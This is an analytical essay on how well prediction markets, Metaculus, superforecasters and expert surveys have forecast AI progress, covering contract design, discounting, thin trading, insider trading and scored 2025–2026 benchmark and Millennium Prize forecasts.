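Real traders rarely stake everything on a small advantage. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed that under one standard model of how traders become more cautious as they stake more of their wealth, the price equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. So the usual reading of a price as the traders' average belief is reasonable, though richer traders count for more.

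### Real money, play money and points

People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. On Manifold they use play money, so a bad bet hurts only their standing on the site. Metaculus has no trading, though it is often listed as a prediction market. It scores its users' forecasts and combines them, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. A prediction market would have to add resolution criteria to list that prediction, and the criteria platforms have chosen vary widely.

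Kalshi's AGI contracts depend on what companies announce. According to *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a crypto wallet that offers the contracts, a company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count, and neither does an unannounced AGI. A separate contract, described in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* tracks a similar contract on Polymarket.

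Metaculus asks about abilities instead. *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single system to do four things:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, given a suitable robot body and written instructions.
- Score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of fields, and 90% on average.
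- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first try.

Longterm Wiki notes that a system might meet these criteria and still not be independent enough to replace human workers. But the model car also makes them harder to meet than LEAP's definition, which leaves out physical work. Metaculus has an easier question on "weakly general" AI, which replaces the car with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and has less demanding language and mathematics tests.

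LEAP surveyed its experts from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so these forecasts come from about the same time:

| Source | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 50% by 2050, if it happens this century |
| Kalshi | April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
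| Polymarket | June 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 12% before 2027 |
| Kalshi | June 2026 | Any company announces AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | A system passes the four tests | 25% by March 2029, 50% by February 2033 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Weakly general AI | 50% by June 2028 |

In June, Kalshi's traders put the chance of an AGI announcement before 2029 at 64%, while the Metaculus forecast for a system that passes its tests by March 2029 was 25%. Both could be right, because a company can announce AGI at any time and under any definition, and has commercial reasons to do so early. Traders who expect companies to exaggerate should pay more for the contract. So a market can remove traders' own reasons to posture, but its price still depends on companies' reasons to exaggerate.

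Kalshi's 73% is therefore not evidence that LEAP's experts are too cautious. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets' central estimates for AGI fall in the 2030s, but Kalshi's prices don't fit that summary because they concern a press release. Kalshi's three prices also look odd together, since they imply a 7% chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 and a 2% chance that it comes in 2030. There is no obvious reason for the chance to fall so fast, and the prices may be imprecise.

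The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved back and forth. It was April 2030 in a copy from February 2025. By April 2025 it was 2031, according to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). It was February 2033 in June 2026, and by October it had moved to 8 November 2030, with the middle half of forecasts running from March 2028 to October 2036. The date for weakly general AI moved to September 2027. A shift of more than two years within a few months should make people wary of comparing a current Metaculus date with a survey from the spring.

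About 1,900 people have chosen to forecast on that question. People who spend their free time forecasting AGI probably take the idea more seriously than most. When Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed a random sample of Swedes in 2024, only 28% thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. The survey shows how unusual Metaculus forecasters may be, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because the Swedes were not experts.

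Metaculus's lack of trading also matters. Its later forecast put superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for ordinary general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, different people answered the two questions, and the general AI question requires building a model car, which may be a strange obstacle for a superintelligence. Still, if market prices conflicted in this way, a trader could profit by buying the shares that were too cheap and selling those that were too expensive, while people on Metaculus can only enter better forecasts and hope that others follow.

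### A dollar in nine years

Traders care about when they get paid as well as whether. Suppose a contract pays $1 in nine years if AGI has arrived by then. A trader believes the chance is 60% and could earn 4.5% a year elsewhere. At that rate, 67 cents invested today grows to about $1 in nine years, since 1.045⁹ is about 1.49. So a Yes share is worth 0.6 × 67, or about 40 cents, to the trader, and a No share is worth 0.4 × 67, or about 27 cents.

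The trader will buy Yes only below 40 cents and No only below 27 cents, which means when Yes costs more than 73 cents. At any Yes price from 40 to 73 cents, they do better by staying out. So nobody who shares their view will correct a price of 45 or 70 cents, even though both are far from what they believe.

Two people can disagree widely and still not trade. Suppose an optimist thinks Yes has a 60% chance and a sceptic thinks it has a 20% chance. The optimist will pay 40 cents for a Yes share and the sceptic will pay 54 cents for a No share. Together they offer 94 cents, but the exchange needs $1 to back a pair of shares, so they can't trade. At these rates, two people must differ by about 49 percentage points before a bet attracts them both.

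Interest on deposits can solve this. If the exchange pays 4.5% a year on money tied up in shares, the trader gives up nothing by waiting, so will buy Yes at anything below 60 cents and No at anything below 40. If it pays 3.5%, the range of Yes prices at which the trader stays out shrinks to about 54 to 64 cents. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket has done so on some long-running contracts. But an exchange can change its rate, so a trader who buys today cannot know what it will pay in 2033.

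The same arithmetic applies to Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2031, which cost 73 cents in June 2026 with four and a half years to run. If traders earned no interest on the money they put in, anyone who put the probability between about 67% and 89% would have had no reason to trade. The upper figure should be a little lower, because Yes pays as soon as a company makes the announcement. Reading the price as a probability of 73%, precise to within a point or two, would be a mistake.

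Traders can sell their shares before the outcome is known. If they plan to do that, they have to forecast what other traders will believe next year, much as the professionals surveyed by Rangvid and colleagues did with share prices. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away might still buy Yes because they expect an exciting product launch to push up the price.

AGI may also change what a dollar is worth. If it makes the economy grow several times faster, interest rates would probably rise, and people might value an extra dollar less because they would already be much richer. A Yes share pays out only if AGI arrives, so traders who expect these changes will pay less for it than the probability they assign to AGI, which makes AGI look less likely than they think it is.

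Contracts on human extinction don't work. Nobody could collect on a Yes share, so it is worthless even to someone who is certain of extinction. A No share that pays a dollar in 2100 is worth about 4 cents today, discounted at 4.5% a year, even to someone who is certain that humanity will survive. The buyers of the two shares must together put up the dollar that the winner receives, but they would offer only about 4 cents.

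Metaculus forecasters don't have to wait for money, but they can only receive a score if people survive. Anyone who cares about their score should therefore put the chance of extinction as close to zero as the site allows. The forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. They may sincerely believe this, but the scoring rule is no evidence that they do.

### Few traders, and arguments over who won

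People trade much more on near-term questions. In December 2025, bets on the release of OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information. By early June 2026, Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had drawn only about $78,000 in trades. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reports that company and financial questions together made up about 1% of Kalshi's total trading. Skilled traders therefore have more to gain elsewhere.

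When few people trade, a market's price gives only a rough probability. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 7% chance in November 2026 that the company's value would fall between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Buying Yes cost 11.1 cents, and buying No cost 96.8. A trader who thought the chance was anywhere between 3.2% and 11.1% had no reason to buy either, and the displayed 7% was the middle of that range.

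Small crowds are common on Metaculus as well. In June 2026, it gave a 70% chance that the two biggest AI companies would pass $1 trillion in combined annual revenue in 2030, based on forecasts from nine people. They may be very good forecasters, but a reader who sees only the 70% figure will probably imagine a larger group.

Disputed outcomes add another risk, because traders have to forecast how a dispute would be settled as well as how the technology will develop. Polymarket settles the AGI contract through a system called UMA, in which an approved user proposes a result and holders of a crypto token vote if someone disputes it. ClearMarket warns that the contract relies on several sources and has no rule for conflicts between them. If an OpenAI executive said on a podcast that the company had "basically" built AGI, and a spokesperson then denied it, traders on both sides could argue that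 they had won. In March 2025 Polymarket settled a contract on a US–Ukraine minerals deal as Yes before the two countries had signed one, and admitted that the result went against its users' expectations.

On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually decides the answer. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, that person promised to judge whether the system that passes Metaculus's tests is general enough to "feel comfortable calling it AGI". In April 2026 a few traders put the chance that the tests are too weak at 76%, which partly reflects their guesses about what the question's writer would feel comfortable calling AGI.

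Traders who aren't sure how a market will settle far-off dates also have a reason to avoid betting on them, which would make the market's date too early. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a trader who had bet heavily on "after 2025" worried about losing everything if AGI arrived after the last year listed. Another replied that the final year normally covers everything later, but that the site would have to decide.

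### Copying and showing off

Everyone on a prediction market can see the current price, but a trader who adopts a price of 14 cents as their own estimate and buys at it expects only to break even. On Metaculus, by contrast, copying the crowd's forecast can earn points. Only people who disagree with the market price expect to gain by trading, so a market doesn't discourage independent forecasts the way a nervous employer might.

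Traders can still follow one another. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* includes a description of the site's main AGI question, which pays according to the year an AI passes a demanding Turing test. The description gives Metaculus's forecast for a similar test. One commenter was pleased that the two sites, which used to disagree widely, now both forecast 2030, "with different definitions though". If Manifold's traders read Metaculus before they bet, the agreement is weak confirmation of either date. The agreement also didn't last. By December 2025, Manifold's traders had moved to even odds of AGI before or after 2036.

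Leaderboards encourage traders to make risky bets for status. Suppose 1,000 people with no skill each start with 1,000 units of play money and put it all on 10-cent shares in different events, each with a true 10% chance of happening. About 100 of them will end up with 10,000 units and fill the top of the leaderboard, while more careful traders with real knowledge might have made 20% and rank far below them. Real money discourages such bets because the other 900 or so would lose their own money, not just points.

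Witkowski and colleagues, who showed why a single prize for the best score encourages bold entries, also designed a competition that avoids the problem. The organiser holds a lottery for one point on each event, and a forecaster's chance of winning it depends on how their score compares with everyone else's. Whoever wins the most points takes the prize. If one of two forecasters says 70%, the other says 50% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25. The first forecaster's chance of winning the point is 50% plus half the difference, or 58%.

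A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely no longer gains by reporting 100%, because doing so lowers their average chance of winning a point, and no single event can earn them more than one. This works if the events are independent, but questions about AI may not be, since one breakthrough can settle several at once. The competition also needs many questions before the winner is likely to be among the best forecasters, because luck plays a large part when there are few.

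### Staff who know the release date

Markets should do especially well when someone knows the answer and can profit from it. In early December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, as The Information reported. The traders could have been lucky or good at reading public hints. But the analytics firm Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*.

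At least one suspicion of insider trading was justified. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 WIRED report that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. The company did not name the employee or disclose the trades.

OpenAI's policy forbids "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets", but does not ban betting outright. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* contrasts it with the policy of the gun maker Smith & Wesson, which bars staff from any position connected to the company. OpenAI's staff could in principle bet on its next release using only public information, though a researcher who has seen the launch plan would struggle to disregard it.

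Most companies have been slower to write rules. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported in March that few of the more than 100 businesses it covered, including banks and law firms, had explicit rules. Google had no comment. On 27 May, US authorities charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, alongside civil violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026). They allege that the engineer made more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for on Google, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that the defence asked the court to dismiss the case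 in September. The case doesn't involve AI releases, but it should worry employees of AI companies who are tempted to bet on inside information.

Kalshi's AGI contract also bars anyone with important non-public information from trading. These rules are fair to other traders, but they make the price less informative because the people who know most about unreleased models must stay out. Partly enforced rules may be worse for accuracy than either full enforcement or no rules, because honest insiders don't trade, while outsiders who fear betting against a dishonest one will trade less or demand a better price.

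Inside knowledge would probably improve market prices on AGI questions much less than on release dates, because an OpenAI employee can know that a model comes out on Thursday, but nobody there knows in the same way what AI will be able to do in 2035.

### Markets inside companies

A company can let its staff trade legally by running a private market. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets had few traders, small prizes and participants who might want to please their managers. Even so, they beat the expert forecasts at all three companies, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25%.

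Their clearest fault was optimism at Google, where traders overpaid for outcomes good for the company. In earlier work, Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that this optimism was stronger among new employees and on days after Google's share price had risen. People who sat near one another also tended to trade alike. Google's traders used play money that they could exchange for raffle tickets, so they had little to lose by betting on what they hoped for. Their trades didn't appear in a newspaper, so their optimism suggests that loyalty or enthusiasm can bias a forecast even without a public audience.

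Staff at AI companies may be at least as enthusiastic, since many joined because they expected AI to progress quickly. An internal market would let sceptical colleagues profit from correcting them. At Google, experienced and successful traders did bet against the optimism, which shrank over time. But Google's questions mostly settled within a few months, so traders could learn from their losses and the worst traders could stop trading. Traders in a market on AGI in 2035 would have almost no losses to learn from until then.

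## Which settings have come closest to what happened?

People in several settings have forecast benchmark results, revenues and mathematical breakthroughs, and many of those forecasts can now be checked, unlike forecasts of AGI in 2035. Most of the ones that can be checked underestimated AI's abilities. The size of the error varied a lot, often more with who was answering than with the setting.

### The 2022 tournament

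By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants gave between June and October 2022 to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
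| Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the other group's 2.3% gets 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

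But across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This fits the earlier point that optimists are more likely to join a field.

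Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that the rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. AI benchmarks don't fit either description, so a rule that does well on nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices could do very badly on them.

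### Two crowds and the same benchmarks

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran contests from 2021 to 2023 in which people forecast scores on benchmarks such as MATH. The contests are unusually helpful for comparing settings because different crowds forecast the same results. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated the results the most. In the first year, the actual MATH score was far out in the upper tail of the forecasts. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

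*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a different account of the same period, in which experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts may describe different experts, since someone who designs a forecasting contest about benchmarks probably follows those benchmarks more closely than most researchers do. In both accounts, nearly everyone's forecasts were too low.

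The gap between Metaculus and Hypermind is some evidence that the setting matters, but the platforms also attract different people. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who answered these probably followed AI.

### An open survey of enthusiasts

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited anyone to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. The starting figures below include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

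| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research, where 1 matches a human expert | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
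| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That is a little generous, because it called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" before correcting the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%. With the corrected score, the median forecast was too low by more than 12 points on two of the five benchmarks and too high by 7 on another. But on the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while assuming no change from the starting scores would have missed by 30.

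The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. It showed $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' combined revenue at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the survey's mistake explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from revenue growing by a factor of nearly five in a year.

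Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for always answering 50%. Some respondents overestimated how reluctant companies would be to disclose risks, expecting OpenAI to avoid admitting to a higher risk and AI companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench.

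These respondents were not typical AI experts. They came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their results don't establish that an open survey of enthusiasts beats a tournament of superforecasters, because they were forecasting one year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT existed. AI Digest and its partners ran another survey in January 2026, but most of its questions are about the end of the year.

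### One forecaster on the record

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in AI Digest's large survey, but later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about having overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. Cotra was also badly wrong about revenue, the question that surprised everyone, with a forecast of about $17 billion that was barely better than the median.

In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts for the end of the year, including a best score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast almost exactly matched the trend. *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. The record had already risen by 20 points, rather than the forecast 15, with seven weeks of the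 year left.

A second forecast failed much faster. METR measures AI systems' "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a system completes with a given success rate. Cotra's median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, up from just under five. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. But Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that 24 hours already looked much too low and that over 100 hours was a better guess. Cotra revised this public forecast within weeks, so forecasting under their own name does not always make people cling to their first answer.

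Cotra also listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage four of the first five and one of the second. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had done two of the easier tasks and probably a third:

- It had finished a Pokémon game in about the time a ten-year-old might take.
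- It had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem.
- It could probably make a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt.

The only harder task AI could arguably do was write a publishable mathematics paper, and people disagreed about whether it could write up its results clearly enough. No AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra's probabilities were proving reasonably accurate, even though Cotra estimated that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. Ten tasks are too few to distinguish good calibration from luck, and Cotra scored them with help from two AI models. Cotra also warns that easily specified tasks are often easier for AI, so progress on this list could overstate general progress.

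### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. That year, forecasters in several settings estimated when AI would solve another, and the questions they answered were similar enough for a rough comparison.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
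| LEAP's median superforecaster | August–September 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | 27% before 2030, 50% by August 2035 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 27% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |
| A Manifold market | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 |
| A second Manifold market, with much less trading | July 2025 | 55% for 2025–2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half" |
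| President of the Clay Institute | June 2025 | AI "very far away" from saying anything serious |

The superforecasters' median comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The other LEAP figures and the last two remarks come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The markets are *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*.

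On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, produced by an unreleased model, that solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted the proof.

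Hassabis came closest. His deadline was about July 2026, so he was two months early, and the first proof came from a rival company. His public statement, made as a company leader with every incentive to promote the company's work, was a better guide than an anonymous panel, a forecasting site or a play-money market. LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities often cited the statement as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly didn't mention it or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of LEAP's authors, called it the biggest influence on his own forecast of 40% by 2030, double the panel's median.

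Inside information was less useful for predicting the date of the Navier-Stokes proof. OpenAI set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, a week before it announced the proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

#### Right about mathematics, wrong about the rules

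The experts' 10% for 2027 will probably score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems before 2027 began. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet, so only a proof published by the end of 2025 could count by the end of 2027. Mayland noticed this and forecast 2%. If the question resolves as "no", the median expert's Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.01 and Mayland's will be 0.0004. Someone who had forecast 90% because they foresaw the proofs of 2026 would score 0.81.

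The 2030 question could resolve as "yes" from late 2028, but that isn't certain. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, which may not count as publication.

The two-year rule could also make the experts' 20% for 2030 look more pessimistic than it was, but it can't explain most of the error. Several experts wrote that the rule made the earlier dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do. Yet Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal but no two-year wait, and its forecasters still gave only 27%. That question does require the AI to work independently, which is stricter than LEAP's "substantially assist". Many of LEAP's low forecasters also doubted the technology itself, writing that these problems needed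 deep new concepts or entirely new kinds of AI.

The Metaculus forecast hardly moved between August 2025 and June 2026, which was less than three months before the first proof. It combined predictions from 17 or 18 people, some of whom had probably not looked at the question again. Metaculus lets people update their predictions at any time, but the forecast stays current only if they do.

### Forecasts that can only look too low

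LEAP has made several other forecasts that reality has caught up with quickly:

| Forecast by LEAP's median expert | Asked | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 | November–December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 33% on the same test by the end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | The same result |
| An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
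| 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 2025 | Probably passed in 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents it as a sign that experts substantially underestimated progress. A commenter below the article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. Still, they expected AI to take five years to get that far.

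On METR's test, the best system's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Before the survey closed, METR measured twice that for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. For the end of the year, superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3 hours, so the groups made nearly the same forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since May, so the true figure is very likely well above all three medians.

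The FrontierMath entry is inferred from Epoch's index. Cotra calculated that a score of 169 on the index corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath, but expected the actual figure to be nearer 80%. The index is now at 174, so AI has probably passed 75% on FrontierMath, which Murphy and colleagues report as the median expert's forecast for 2030.

Any list of LEAP's results drawn up now will contain too many underestimates, however good the panel is, because underestimates can be confirmed sooner. If experts forecast 33% by 2030 and AI gets there in 2026, the error is clear four years early, but a forecast of 90% couldn't be shown to be too high until 2030. The benchmark questions in AI Digest's survey don't have this problem, because they all had the same fixed date and the survey's organisers scored every one. Those questions also showed the most mixed errors, with some forecasts too high and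 others too low.

The AI Impacts surveys could provide a fairer long-term test. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out in 2017 that researchers expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within a decade, so the results would show how reliable individual experts are. That decade is almost over. A useful score would have to cover every milestone whose forecast date has passed, including those AI hasn't reached. Judges would also have to decide what counts as reaching a milestone, since "folding laundry" could mean folding one towel in a laboratory or a family's washing.

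### Company leaders and annual predictions

Hassabis's nearly correct forecast was specific and concerned work his own company was doing. Leaders' forecasts about AI in general have a worse record so far. Musk said in December 2024 that AI more intelligent than any single human was increasingly likely by the end of 2025. Two weeks after that deadline, Cotra was fairly sure that AI could not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old or organise a child's birthday party. Musk's forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading, though "more intelligent" is vague enough for him to dispute this.

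The dates that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis gave have not passed yet, so the leaders' record on AGI is one clear miss and no hits. That is little evidence of whether their other forecasts will be right.

Few named forecasters publish predictions every year and then grade them, as the annual *State of AI Report* does. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The ten from 2025 did worse, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

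It's impossible to tell whether 33 out of 69 is a good score, because the report gives no probabilities. A forecaster who gave each prediction a 50% chance would be well calibrated, but one who gave each a 90% chance would be badly overconfident. The grades also depend on loose wording. The report had predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard", and counted a hit when Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for web development, while noting that this wasn't an overall lead. The people who predicted "AGI 2027" will grade that prediction themselves next year, under the same rules.

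### How many separate tests is this?

AI forecasting questions are rarely independent, so several misses are weaker evidence against a forecaster than they would otherwise be. Better training methods or more computing power can raise scores in mathematics, programming and hacking at once. Epoch AI notes that results on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying "capability". If a forecaster correctly gives each of five independent events a 10% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That chance is higher if the events tend to happen together.

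Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance of very fast AI progress. Each of the five events has a 60% chance if progress is very fast and about a 1.2% chance if it isn't. Each event then has an overall chance of 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.012, or about 10%, as before. But the chance that all five happen is now about 0.15 × 0.6⁵, or 1.2%, which is more than a thousand times what it would be if the events were independent. So if all five happened, the forecaster may still have been perfectly calibrated, and a single surprise, very fast progress, would explain all of them.

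The same reasoning limits what the XPT's results can prove. Multiplying each group's probabilities for the four AI outcomes gives about one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If they were really one test repeated four times, the right comparison would be between the groups' typical probabilities for a single outcome, which favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. The true ratio is probably between these, and closer to 3 to 1, because three of the four outcomes involve the same kind of language model and two involve competition mathematics.

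Asking more questions doesn't help much. Twenty questions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as two independent ones, by the formula for averages given earlier. Questions on other subjects would help show who is generally accurate, but not who understands AI.

Repeating the exercise over time works better, because forecasters can learn from each round. People who forecast 2023's benchmarks already knew how badly they had underestimated 2022's. If they had learned the right lesson, they should have been about as likely to be too high as too low. Yet forecasts in Steinhardt's contests were too low in both years. AI Digest's forecasters erred in both directions on benchmarks in 2025, and most of the forecasts above for 2026 were too low again. Forecasts were therefore too low in three rounds out of four. A fair coin tossed four times would come up heads at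 least three times about 31% of the time, so the direction of the errors alone is not strong evidence of a lasting bias. Their size is stronger evidence, since some outcomes fell in ranges to which forecasters had given only a few per cent probability.

### Did the settings differ?

On the Millennium Prize question, an expert panel, a group of superforecasters, a scoring website and the busier of two markets all gave between 20% and 31% for roughly the same event. The four settings differ in pay, anonymity and whether people can see one another's forecasts. There is no clear sign here that any of these features had a large effect on accuracy, although differences in the rules could hide a moderate one. The other market gave 55%, but it had so little trading that a few people could have set the price.

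In the XPT, by contrast, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions under the same rules, and the experts gave, on average, two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters to what AI actually achieved. There were also wide gaps between groups in Steinhardt's contests. So knowing who made a forecast seems to have been more informative than knowing the setting. LEAP is a partial exception. Its experts and superforecasters mostly agree, possibly because superforecasters paid more attention to AI after 2022.

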